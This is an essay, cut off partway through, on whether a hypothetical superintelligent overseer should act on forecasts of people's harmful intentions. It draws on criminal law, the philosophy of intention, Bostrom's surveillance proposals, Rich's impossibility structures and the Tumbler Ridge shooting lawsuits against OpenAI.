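# Predictive intervention on intentions by a superintelligent overseer

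## What a predictive overseer is and what it could read

A superintelligent overseer is a hypothetical system, far more capable than any person, tasked with preventing grave harm among human beings. It might find out that someone is going to do harm before that person has done anything. A flag is the overseer's report that a person has a harmful plan or disposition. Pre-emption, popularly known as pre-crime, is acting on a flag so that the foreseen act never happens. Criminal law, the philosophy of action and the study of catastrophic risk all bear on whether an overseer should ever pre-empt, and on what evidence.

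Suppose a man comes to want his business partner dead. He decides to poison him, makes a plan, buys the poison and pours it into his partner's whisky. The overseer's design determines when it steps in.

The simplest design is response after the fact. The partner drinks, and the overseer then calls an ambulance, identifies the poisoner and passes the evidence to a court. This requires a good record of what people did. In another design, interception, the overseer acts while the man is pouring, by sounding an alarm or having a machine it controls knock the glass away. Interception requires speed and the ability to tell a man pouring poison from a man pouring water. Both designs are violation-only detection, because the overseer waits until someone has done a forbidden act or is doing one.

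Pre-emption starts earlier than interception. The overseer might act on Monday, when the man has a plan, or a year before, when he has only the sort of character that leads to such plans. To act this early it needs a forecast, which it could build from what the man has done, said or written or, if some technology allowed it, from what goes on in his head. An interception leaves a glass of poison that anyone can test, but a pre-emption may leave nothing to test, since the act that would have proved the overseer's flag right never took place. Pre-emption does not have to mean arrest. The God Machine, an imagined computer that would change people's minds as they settled on a grave crime, would leave them at liberty.

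### Where the idea comes from

Roman law held that no one suffers punishment for a thought (*cogitationis poenam nemo patitur*). The jurist Ulpian stated the rule in the early third century, the compilers of Justinian's *Digest* kept it in the sixth, and lawyers still accept it. The legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow, in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), calls the rule all but unquestioned and its true justification "something of a mystery". One traditional justification is that a court cannot punish what it cannot know. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone gave this reason, holding that no earthly court could search the heart, though he thought a fixed design to do an unlawful act was almost as heinous as the act. An overseer able to read intentions would remove that justification, but others might survive. Ulpian's rule also covers only punishment. Warning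 a man, watching him or locking up his poison may be objectionable, but none of these is obviously a punishment.

The word "pre-crime" comes from "The Minority Report" (1956), a novelette by the American science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick. Three mutants called "precogs" foresee crimes up to two weeks ahead, and a police division called Precrime arrests the people they name. Its head, John Anderton, boasts of having cut felonies by 99.8 per cent but admits that the people he detains have broken no law. The precogs then name Anderton himself as the future murderer of a man he has never heard of. They can do this before he has any grudge, wish or plan because they foresee acts rather than read minds.

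Dick's story therefore separates a forecast of what someone will do from a report of what he intends now, either of which a flag might give. A forecast that a man will poison his partner can be correct before he has any intention of doing so, and he can intend it without ever going through with it. The plot also shows that a forecast can change what a person does if he reads it. Anderton kills in the first forecast. In the second, he has read the first and refrains. In the third, which takes both into account, he kills after all, and this is what happens.

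The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought prevention of this kind into the study of catastrophic risk in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. In the default condition, states have too little capacity for preventive policing to make it virtually impossible for individuals to do things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. The world also has a limited capacity for global governance. Finally, human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if they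 suffered greatly for it, so threats of punishment do not deter them. If a weapon of mass destruction became easy to make at home, Bostrom argues, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anybody who began preparing to use one.

Bostrom sketches such a system under the name "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software classifies the wearer's activities from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a human officer, who can ask the wearer to explain or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. In a small fraction of cases, the wearer does not stop after repeated warnings and faces arrest or another penalty. He calculates that the scheme would cost about US$140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The tag records outward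 activity, not thoughts. The scheme falls between interception and pre-emption because the officers respond to visible conduct that matters mainly for what it would lead to.

Bostrom also mentions a cruder measure, which is to preemptively jail anyone who has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, according to unreliable indicators. At exactly 1 per cent, the state would jail 99 people who would not have made an attempt for each one who would have. He expects that, after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. This is a guess about public opinion in a desperate world, and he does not recommend the policy.

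Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He lists dangers of intense surveillance, such as protecting despots from rebellion and making people afraid to say anything unusual, but he does not weigh them against the benefits. He considers building the system in advance and keeping it mostly idle, because a new threat might allow only hours or days of warning. He concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. He concludes that the hypothesis provides one reason for stronger preventive policing, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He told Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". His argument starts from harms far larger than the poisoner's murder of one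 person. He remarks that the Panopticon would also help with ordinary crime, but a case for pre-empting an ordinary murder would need other premises.

### The stages from thought to act

An overseer could in principle detect any of the several conditions between the first dark thought about the partner and his death.

| Stage | Definition | The poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Passing fantasy | An imagined event that the person entertains without setting out to bring it about | He pictures the partner's funeral during a dull meeting |
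| Disposition | A standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, which may never arise | He is a man who answers humiliation with revenge |
| Desire | An inclination towards an outcome, which can exist alongside contrary inclinations | He wants the partner dead, and also wants to keep the partner's customers |
| Intention | A settled commitment to do something | He decides to poison him |
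| Plan | An intention filled in with means, times and steps | Thursday, after closing, in the whisky |
| Preparation | An act that makes the intended act possible or easier without being part of it | He buys the poison |
| Attempt | The beginning of the intended act itself, which may still fail | He pours the poison into the glass |
| Completed act | The person has done the forbidden thing and the harm has followed | The partner drinks and dies |

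People usually follow this order, but not always. A disposition is not really a step, since it lasts through all the others and may date from childhood. Some people attack without a plan. Others prepare before they have decided, and someone might buy poison while still considering whether to use it. In the English case of *Cunliffe v Goodman*, a landlord had applied for licences to demolish her building, but she might not have got them and the project might not have been profitable. The court had to decide whether she intended the demolition or was still only contemplating it.

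Criminal courts are most familiar with the border between preparation and attempt. Briggs (2018) explains in *Criminal Attempts* that the law generally does not criminalise a person's first acts of planning or preparing, but treats acts that come close to the full offence as attempts. The philosopher Sarah Paul points out that an attempt by definition lacks the harmful result, so legal theorists need some other account of what must be true for an attempt to have occurred.

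Conduct alone often leaves the stage uncertain. Mendlow borrows an example from the legal scholar Glanville Williams, in which a man walks up to a haystack, fills his pipe and lights a match. He may want a smoke, or the pipe may be a cover for arson. If he later confesses and the court believes him, the doubt is gone. Mendlow distinguishes executory evidence, meaning acts a person does to carry out an intention, from expressive evidence, such as a confession, a remark to an accomplice or a diary entry. He suggests that expressive evidence may well be better. An overseer that could observe only outward movements would see the poisoner buy something that also kills rats. It would know far more if it could also read his diary.

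### What an intention is

The most important of these distinctions for an overseer is between desire and intention. The most influential modern account of it is by Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that people are planning creatures. They decide in advance what to do, sometimes between options that attract them equally, and deciding changes how they think afterward. He is objecting to an older approach that reduced an intention to a combination of desires and beliefs, so that a man intends to poison his partner if he wants his partner dead and believes that poison will kill him.

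Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) starts from the question of why people plan ahead. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it beforehand, and people have to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. His intentions also rule out some options. He plans to meet an old friend in the afternoon, so he can't take an afternoon limousine. That leaves a cab and a bus, which he compares on speed, convenience and cost.

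Once the poisoner has decided to act on Thursday, his thinking changes in the same way. He has to find a poison and an occasion. He rules out a supplier who delivers on Friday and turns down an invitation for Thursday. When Thursday comes, he will normally at least try.

Intentions also resist reconsideration. Suppose the partner does him an unexpected kindness on Wednesday. A mere wish for the partner's death might fade, but if he intends to kill him, he will tend to carry on, perhaps without weighing the kindness at all, because he has not reopened the question. Bratman stresses that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider and mostly rely on habit. So a man can keep an intention that he would reasonably have given up if he had stopped to think, and a question from a friend at the right moment might be enough to end it. Some changes do oblige him to think again, such as coming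 to believe that the killing is impossible, since he cannot rationally go on intending what he believes he cannot do.

Desires are much less constrained than intentions. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. In Mendlow's example of murder, someone who intends to kill has committed himself to watching for an opportunity, taking it when practicable and avoiding anything that would make the killing impossible. Someone who only wants to kill has made none of these commitments, and may not be very unusual.

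This gives an overseer something definite to look for, but consistency is a standard of rationality that people do not always meet. People can also try for things that, on Bratman's view, they do not strictly intend. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, knowing that they are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. He sensibly aims at both to improve his chance of hitting one. Since it would be irrational to intend two results he knows to be incompatible, Bratman concludes that the player does not intend to hit either particular target, only to try for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) records a different answer, on which he intends both and the demand for consistency does not always hold. A poisoner who prepared two methods that could not both work would be just as serious as one who chose a single method, and an overseer that treated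 the inconsistency as a sign of idle fantasy would miss him.

Some philosophers doubt that intending is a separate state of mind. Michael Thompson, drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe's work, holds that someone who intends an act is already on the way to doing it, however little has happened so far. If he is right, the man who has decided on Thursday has in a thin sense begun, and pre-emption differs less from interception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises some awkward cases for this view. A person can buy flour and eggs intending to bake but not turn on the oven until the following week, and it seems natural to say that the baking starts with the oven. A person can also plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which takes no preparation. Most work in the field treats intending as a state that can exist before any step towards the act. An overseer would have to detect that state to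 flag the poisoner before he bought anything.

R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law whom Mendlow quotes at length, divides active thoughts by what it takes to complete them. Fantasising and contemplating can lead to action, but a person can complete them entirely in his head. Decisions and intentions are complete only when he acts on them, so if the man decides to poison his partner and then does nothing, his decision is frustrated. Mendlow takes this to show that the ban on punishing thought is hardest to justify for intentions.

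Desire fits Duff's division less neatly. The man's wish to see his partner dead is not complete in thought, since the partner is still alive, but it doesn't require him to act either. If the partner died of a heart attack, the wish would be satisfied, even though the man would not have carried out his intention to poison him.

### Hard cases

Suppose the man resolves to poison his partner if the partner cheats him again. This conditional intention can have all the features of an ordinary one. He may have chosen and bought the poison and stopped debating the matter. But Bratman counts a conditional intention as realized when its condition never comes about, so if the partner stays honest, the man will have kept his resolution without hurting anyone.

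American courts have accepted conditional intentions as real ones. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), which Mendlow discusses, the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who would kill only if necessary to get the car could satisfy a statute that requires an intent to cause death. The proof of Holloway's intention seems to have come entirely from his accomplice, who testified that they planned to leave the drivers unharmed but that he, the accomplice, would have used his gun on one who gave him a "hard time". Holloway had already taken cars, however, while the man with the poison has not yet done anything to his partner.

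A flag on him could describe his mind exactly and still be a false positive, a flag on someone who would not have done the harm. If the chance that the partner cheats again is one in ten, and the man would then go through with it half the time, the chance of a poisoning is one in twenty. An overseer that reported only that he intends to kill would leave out the partner's conduct, on which most of the danger depends.

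A rehearsed revenge fantasy presents the opposite difficulty, because it can look more like a plan than many plans do. Every night the man goes through the dose, the glass and the expression on his partner's face. This detail does not make it a plan. In the fantasy he already has the poison, and he never finds out where to buy it. He would happily accept a dinner invitation for Thursday, and when Thursday has passed he has not failed at anything, because by Duff's criterion the thought was complete each time he had it.

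Courts have also struggled to tell fantasy from true intention. Mendlow cites the "Cannibal Cop" case, *United States v. Valle* (2015), on how important and difficult this is in conspiracy prosecutions. An overseer that read only the words and images in Valle's thoughts would do no better than a court with his diary. It would have to follow how those thoughts bear on his other beliefs and his actions, and keep watching, since a fantasy can become an intention without any visible change.

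The violent temper that nobody has ever provoked involves no thought of harm. It is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never falls. It resembles the conditional intention in that the man would do violence if something happened. But the man with the temper has decided nothing, has no means in mind and has ruled nothing out, and he may not know he has the temper. An overseer that listened to his every thought on a quiet day could find no trace of it, and would have to infer it from his physiology, his history or the behaviour of people like him.

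Duff's division has no place for a temper, because a temper is not an act of thinking. The consensus against punishing thought does cover it, at least as the legal theorist Alan Brudner states that consensus in the passage that opens Mendlow's essay. Brudner includes "inclinations, or states of character" that have not shown themselves in conduct. An overseer that flagged a temper would be reporting something the person never chose and could not cancel by changing his mind, whereas the poisoner chose his plan and could still give it up before Thursday.

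## Whether watching only for violations turns into acting before them

An overseer under violation-only detection leaves the poisoner alone until he pours. There is a short argument that no overseer would keep to this for long:

1. The overseer's task is to prevent grave harm.
2. A system that can recognise violations reliably will see many of them coming.
3. Anyone who foresees a grave harm, could prevent it and waits is answerable for it.
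4. The overseer will therefore act on its flags, and its promise to judge only acts will lapse.

To recognise a murder on Thursday, the overseer has to be able to tell poison from water, and a deliberate poisoning from an accidental mix-up of bottles. By then it will probably know about the quarrel and the purchase. If it waits and the partner dies, his family will ask why it did nothing on Wednesday, and the overseer's designers may find it easier to change the rule that it must wait than to defend it.

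The argument is weak as logic because a designer can reasonably reject any of its premises. It is more convincing as a prediction of what people would demand after an overseer had advance warning and failed to save someone.

### What the overseer is for

The overseer's task is by definition to prevent grave harm, but that task can be read in more than one way. In *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, the criminal-law theorist Kimberly Kessler Ferzan counts protecting citizens from harm among the state's most critical roles. States divide that role among their institutions. A fire brigade is meant to limit losses, so it will inspect a building before anything burns, whereas a criminal court responds to breaches of the law. A judge who hears that a stranger is planning a robbery can tell the police, but she cannot sentence him for it.

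The overseer's designers have a similar choice. They could instruct it to keep the number of poisonings as low as possible, and then it would have to justify every day it leaves the man alone. Or they could instruct it only to stop anyone who is poisoning someone else. Under the narrower instruction, it has nothing to do on Wednesday, however much it knows, and it doesn't fail at its task by waiting.

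Under the narrower instruction, someone would die whenever an interception failed. The designers would have to accept this in advance, and they might change their minds after a death. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), the law professor Michael Rich draws on the legal scholar William Stuntz to explain that criminal law keeps growing because political pressures drive legislators to add penalties and discourage them from removing any. If the designers faced the same pressures, they would broaden the overseer's instructions after each failure and never narrow them again.

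### Whether recognising a crime means foreseeing it

Technology has increased both the harm people can do and their presumed ability to predict it, according to Misrule of Law's *The Preventive State* (2025), a review of the American lawyer Alan Dershowitz's book of the same name. The argument that watching only for violations turns into acting before them depends on a more specific claim, that any overseer able to recognise violations can also forecast them.

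A simple detector can recognise a violation without tracking anyone's intentions. A whisky glass with a chemical sensor in its base could sound an alarm at poison without any information about who poured it or why. But the same glass would do nothing about a man who loosened a stair rail. An overseer that had to recognise every kind of grave violation would need to understand what people were doing, and their movements often don't show this clearly. A man who lights a match beside a haystack may or may not mean to burn it. The overseer would have to form some view of his aim, and the best evidence for that often comes from days before he acts.

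The designers could still keep the overseer from using such evidence early. They might have it store recordings unread until a sensor detects an attempt, or delete whatever it infers about a plan. They might also put a filter in front of it that releases only a flag. Each design has a drawback. For example, an overseer that reviews recordings only after the alarm can identify the poisoner, but it cannot have a machine ready beside the glass when the attempt begins.

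Deciding in advance not to collect a certain kind of warning about anyone is different from ignoring a warning about one man. This distinction helps answer the further complaint that designers who choose not to look have made themselves blind. Postal services carry sealed letters, some of which must contain plans for crimes, but few people hold the postal service responsible for a murder because it did not open them.

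Some violations also happen without warning. A man who kills during a pub quarrel may have had no plan a minute earlier. An overseer that pre-empted every plan it found would still need to intercept violations as they happen.

### Whether foresight creates a duty

English and American common law impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. A passer-by who foresees a drowning and walks on has usually broken no law. A duty to act arises from particular relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

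An overseer tasked with preventing grave harm looks more like the therapist than the passer-by, so it probably has some duty, but that doesn't settle what it may do. A neighbour who overhears the poisoner's plan ought to warn the partner, but he may not lock the man in a cellar to make him change his mind. Likewise, an overseer could owe the partner a warning without having any right to detain the man.

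The premise also equates waiting with letting the harm happen. A lifeguard who watches a weak swimmer from five metres away is not neglecting him if she can reach him in time, but she is responsible if waiting makes him more likely to drown. Whether the overseer can wait in the same way depends on whether it can act fast enough to prevent the harm.

### Why a faster overseer could wait longer

Suppose a harm will occur at time *T* unless someone stops it, and the overseer needs time *L* to recognise what is happening and intervene. It can then wait until *T* − *L*. The value of *L* may be several days for a police force, whose officers have to assess the report, obtain a warrant and find the man, but less than a second for a machine already in the bar.

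A more capable overseer can foresee the poisoning earlier, but it can also wait longer before responding. The argument for collapse leaves out this second ability. One of the main reasons people act on early signs is that they would otherwise arrive too late, and greater speed removes that reason.

If the overseer waits, the man may give up the plan, and then nobody has interfered with someone who was never going to kill. If he goes ahead, the evidence against him is much better. Suppose the overseer has flagged 1,000 people with plans to kill, of whom 200 would go through with it if left alone. Acting early means interfering with all 1,000, while waiting until they strike means interfering with only 200. If the interceptor fails once in a thousand attempts, waiting leads to one death for every 5,000 people flagged. If it fails once in ten, waiting leads to 20 deaths for every 1,000 people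 flagged, and few people would think the restraint justified that. The figures are invented, but they show that the strength of the case for waiting depends on how reliable the interceptor is.

An overseer that works out in a millisecond that the man is pouring poison can still only telephone someone if it has no machine in the room. To wait until the last second everywhere, it would need sensors and machines everywhere. Even in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, a human officer has to respond, and help may have to travel. An overseer that acted early would need far less equipment, perhaps just a line to the local police. Waiting longer therefore spares people who would have changed their minds, but everyone has to live with much more machinery around them.

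The overseer may also know about the plan the whole time it waits. It might move a machine nearer to the bar on Thursday afternoon because of what it knows. That would be acting on a flag, even though the man loses nothing and never finds out. So an overseer that relies on speed can more easily keep a rule against interfering with people before they act than a rule against foreseeing what they will do.

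### Harms that leave no late moment

Waiting for a violation is much harder to defend if someone plans to release a dangerous pathogen than if they plan to poison a drink. The release could take a second and look like ordinary laboratory work. The overseer could knock a poisoned glass away before anyone drank from it, but it would have no such simple remedy once the pathogen had begun to spread.

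The size of the harm matters as much as the speed. Bostrom's death toll for the devastation of civilization is about 1.2 billion people. If an interceptor failed once in a million attempts, waiting until the final second to stop one such plan would still result in 1,200 deaths on average. The same interceptor would be close to perfect against a single poisoning. An overseer would therefore have reason to act against the pathogen plan during preparation or sooner, unless it could also contain an outbreak after the release.

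An overseer that waits for a violation can still act in time to prevent harms that take a long time to arrive. If the man posts a poisoned bottle that will take a week to reach his partner, he completes his part on the first day and the overseer has six more to deal with the bottle. Waiting fails when the interval between the person's last act and the point at which nobody can undo the damage is short or invisible.

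An exception that let the overseer act early against people planning to release a pathogen would be hard to keep narrow. To find those few people, the overseer would have to look for plans among a great many others, and it would also find a man planning to poison his partner. If it let him go ahead, his partner's family could accurately say that it had known. If a rule allowed early action only against catastrophes, the overseer would have to wait, but it would already know about his plan, which would make waiting hard to justify.

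### How criminal law has moved towards preparation

Criminal law has already moved some way in the direction the argument predicts, though the English law of attempts keeps the older position. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person who intends to commit an offence is guilty of an attempt only if he does something "more than merely preparatory" to it. In *R v Geddes* (1996), staff found a man in the lavatory block of a school where he had no business, and he left behind a rucksack containing a knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because, although he had made preparations, he had never approached a pupil.

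Legislators have responded to gaps like this by making some kinds of preparation offences in themselves. Some of these offences are old or narrow, such as carrying burglary tools away from home. Section 5 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 is much broader. It applies to anyone who, intending to commit acts of terrorism or help someone else commit them, engages in "any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention". The prosecution does not have to prove that the person had a particular attack in mind, because the section also covers preparation for acts of terrorism generally. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

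The poisoner would not normally fall under section 5, because British law limits terrorism to certain serious acts or threats made for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. If he meant to poison a minister to change government policy, buying the poison would complete the offence. Buying a train ticket to the minister's constituency might also complete it, if the prosecution could prove why he bought the ticket.

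Section 5 requires some conduct, so it does not punish thought alone. But when that conduct can be as innocent as buying a ticket, nearly all of the guilt depends on the intention. A court that convicts on this basis is much closer to judging a plan than a court that convicts a man for pouring poison. The American legal scholar Dru Stevenson, whom Rich cites, describes a similar but wider change in criminal law, from prohibiting only the most culpable behaviour to prohibiting harmful conduct in as many situations as possible.

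This is evidence that societies with a duty to prevent harm tend to act earlier, but it is weaker evidence about a superintelligent overseer. One practical reason for section 5 is that police who wait for a bomber to begin his attempt may be too late to stop him. An overseer that could disable the bomb at the last second would not have this reason to act early, though it would probably inherit laws that people wrote with slow police in mind.

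### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge killings

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, for "furtherance of violent activities". She had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to Financial Express, citing an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*. About a dozen employees examined the messages. Some believed the company should tell the Canadian authorities, others doubted that the case met the standard for involving them, and the company's leadership chose not to report it.

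OpenAI's standard was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy, so it responded to a violation but declined to act on a forecast of harm.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her young half-brother at home. She went on to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) with what it knew about her.

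The Canadian government demanded safety changes from OpenAI the same month, and the company committed to notifying the authorities about credible threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The company had also discovered that she had kept using ChatGPT after the ban. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

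OpenAI changed its procedures more visibly than the wording of its standard for telling the police about users. In late April it said that it had strengthened how it assessed and escalated possible threats and had become better at detecting repeat violators, as Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* reports. It also wrote that some risks become clear only over time, from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. But its blog, as quoted in Ta Nea's *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του ChatGPT από τον δράστη* (2026), still described telling the police when conversations pointed to an imminent and credible risk to others. A company can report many more people without changing that wording if it interprets "imminent" and "credible" more broadly.

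Families of the victims began suing OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) reports that students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

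The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders vetoed it. The September complaints add that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, and that the company put its reputation ahead of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes a statement from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a report and decided against one. The rest is disputed, and the court had made no finding on it by early December 2026.

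On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss 41 suits over the shooting, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot and that they had no duty to alert the police. One plaintiff had relied on the duty that California places on psychotherapists. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. OpenAI added that the shooter's use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

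In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, including passages with tactical advice on weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). On 17 December she was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia. The question of the company's liability is still undecided.

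The case gives some support to the claim that people hold a forewarned party answerable. OpenAI applied its stated standard and acted on the breach of its own rules, and it still faced a government's demands and dozens of lawsuits. But the critics are judging with hindsight. Nobody sues over a flagged user who never hurt anyone, so the lawsuits cannot show how many such people would have been reported to the police under an earlier threshold. Besides objecting to OpenAI's silence, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT was a defective product and responded badly to a troubled teenager, a complaint that would not apply to an overseer that only watched.

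OpenAI also could not wait as a fast overseer could. It had no way to intercept anyone in Tumbler Ridge, so it could either tell the police early or do nothing useful. By banning her, it also cut off the account it had been watching. If the company is right that her later messages never mentioned the school, it might never have seen the signs of imminent violence that a rule of waiting requires. RCMP officers had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms from it. An overseer with both sets of records would have had a stronger reason for concern than either OpenAI or the RCMP had alone. Nobody can say whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the killings.

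### Making a crime impossible for everyone

Section 5 and OpenAI's standard both require somebody to decide what a particular person intends. The "perfect preventive state" that Rich describes avoids this by using government mandates to make certain crimes practically impossible for everyone.

Rich calls the devices that do this "impossibility structures" and separates them from ordinary crime prevention. A camera at a traffic light makes it unwise to run a red light, while a car that brakes automatically makes it impossible. Courts order convicted drunk drivers to fit a lock that tests their breath before the engine starts, but this is still traditional crime control, because a judge has first made a finding about the driver. A law requiring the lock in every new car would create an impossibility structure.

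Rich's main example is the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, which the US government and the car industry began developing together in 2008. It would measure alcohol from the driver's breath or skin and keep the car from moving if the level was over the legal limit. Drunk drivers were involved in accidents that killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, and the police made more than 1.4 million arrests for drunk driving in 2010. A working system would prevent most of those deaths and remove the need for most of those arrests. It would also treat all drivers alike, whereas police officers choose whom to stop, sometimes by race or neighbourhood.

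A similar measure against the poisoner would be a law allowing rat poison to be sold only inside sealed traps. This would keep the poison from him without anyone needing to know why he wanted it. But an honest farmer who needs loose poison for an awkward barn could not get it either, because the law would ignore his intentions too. Rich treats this as a general problem. Most criminal prohibitions depend on the person's state of mind, or on circumstances that no device can measure perfectly, so a structure has to block some innocent conduct or let some crimes through.

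Impossibility structures can also gather a good deal of information. A filter that blocks illegal websites collects information about which legal ones a person visits. A device that limits a car's speed could easily hold a tracker, and Rich expects intense pressure from government and industry to add one. A structure needs more information when it has to separate crimes from lawful acts more finely. Bars on a window collect none, because they don't have to distinguish a burglar from anyone else.

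Determined offenders will get round some structures, and Rich worries that these will be the most dangerous offenders. If the police have moved officers to other crimes, these offenders may face little risk of arrest. Others will switch methods or commit a different crime. A man who cannot buy loose poison, for example, may push his partner down the stairs. A structure also makes a failed attempt weaker evidence of intent. Someone who knows that his car will not start if he is over the limit may turn the key just to check whether he is, and an observer could not tell him from a man who wanted to drive drunk.

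Rich's remaining objections concern what a society loses when nobody can break a rule. A driver may need to exceed the speed limit to get an injured passenger to hospital. Civil-rights activists sat in at segregated businesses in alleged violation of trespass laws, and Mildred and Richard Loving overturned Virginia's ban on interracial marriage by challenging their convictions under it. Fallon (2024), in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, likewise argues that moral, political and legal change requires a marginal amount of illegality. Punishment also teaches people that an act is wrong, and trials let the public argue about whether a law is just. When a structure silently removes an option, people have no occasion to learn or object. In the 1970s, however, when a US agency briefly required cars that would not start until the driver had fastened the seatbelt, Congress ended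 the requirement after a public outcry.

For most offences, Rich thinks the harm of perfect prevention outweighs the benefit. He wrote in the *New York Times* that nobody has a right to commit crimes, but that perfect prevention threatens people's right to be free in their thoughts, "even when those thoughts turn to crime", as he puts it in *The Perfect Non-Crime*. Among his examples, this objection applies better to a drug that suppresses anti-social desires than to a sealed trap, which leaves the poisoner as free as before to want his partner dead.

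Several of these drawbacks are also small in the case of murder. People hardly ever need to commit murder to protest against an unjust law, and they would still learn that murder is wrong without new murders. But a murderer can use almost anything, so a state that tried to make all murder impossible would have to restrict everyday objects such as kitchen knives. Impossibility structures work best against crimes that need something rare. A dangerous pathogen may be rare enough for a state to keep it from everyone without a legitimate use, which would allow the overseer to wait longer before intervening in plans to release it. With the home-made weapon that Bostrom fears, a state could make the crime impossible only by taking ordinary materials away from everybody.

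## How well intentions and dispositions predict acts

A law that keeps loose rat poison off the shelves applies to everyone, so nobody has to judge a particular buyer's intentions. Pre-emption targets one man, so before the overseer acts against the poisoner on Monday, it needs good evidence that he would otherwise pour the poison on Thursday. The strength of the evidence available depends largely on whether he has made up his mind yet.

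### Reading an intention and forecasting one

If a person has already decided to act, the overseer could in principle read his intention from his diary or his brain. A report of that intention would be true or false when it is made. If he hasn't decided, the overseer has no intention to read yet and can only forecast whether he will form one.

To make a simple forecast, the overseer takes what it knows about a man, such as his age, his debts and an old conviction for assault. It finds people in its records who were like him in these respects and counts how many went on to kill. If 3 in 1,000 did, it gives him a 0.3 per cent chance of killing. Any other man with the same details would get the same figure, even if one of the two will decide to kill next month and the other never will. The forecast is therefore statistical evidence about a type of person.

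A reading is evidence about this person because it depends on what he has actually decided. If he drops the plan on Wednesday, an accurate reader stops reporting the intention, but the forecast hardly changes because his age and debts are the same. His intention, unlike his age, is also what would lead him to pour the poison.

Courts care about this difference. In an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. Any one spectator probably got in without paying, but most people think it would be wrong to find against him on that ground alone, because the same reasoning would justify finding against all 499 who bought tickets.

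The boundary is less sharp for a very capable overseer. As it adds details, the group of people like the poisoner shrinks until he is the only member, leaving no one else from whom to calculate a rate. The overseer would then have to rely on a model of his mind. If the model shows that he answers humiliation with revenge, that is evidence about him, but of a disposition. The overseer would still have to forecast whether anyone will humiliate him.

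A reading also leaves something to forecast, because a man who intends to kill on Monday may not do it on Thursday.

### How often people do what they intend

Psychologists have studied the gap between intention and action for decades, mostly by asking people what they intend to do and checking later whether they did it. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier research) covering 422 studies. The average correlation between intention and later behaviour was 0.53, as Sheeran and Webb report in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016). Psychologists consider that large, and intentions generally predict behaviour better than attitudes or personality do. But differences in intention accounted for only about 28 per cent (0.53 squared) of the variation in what people did.

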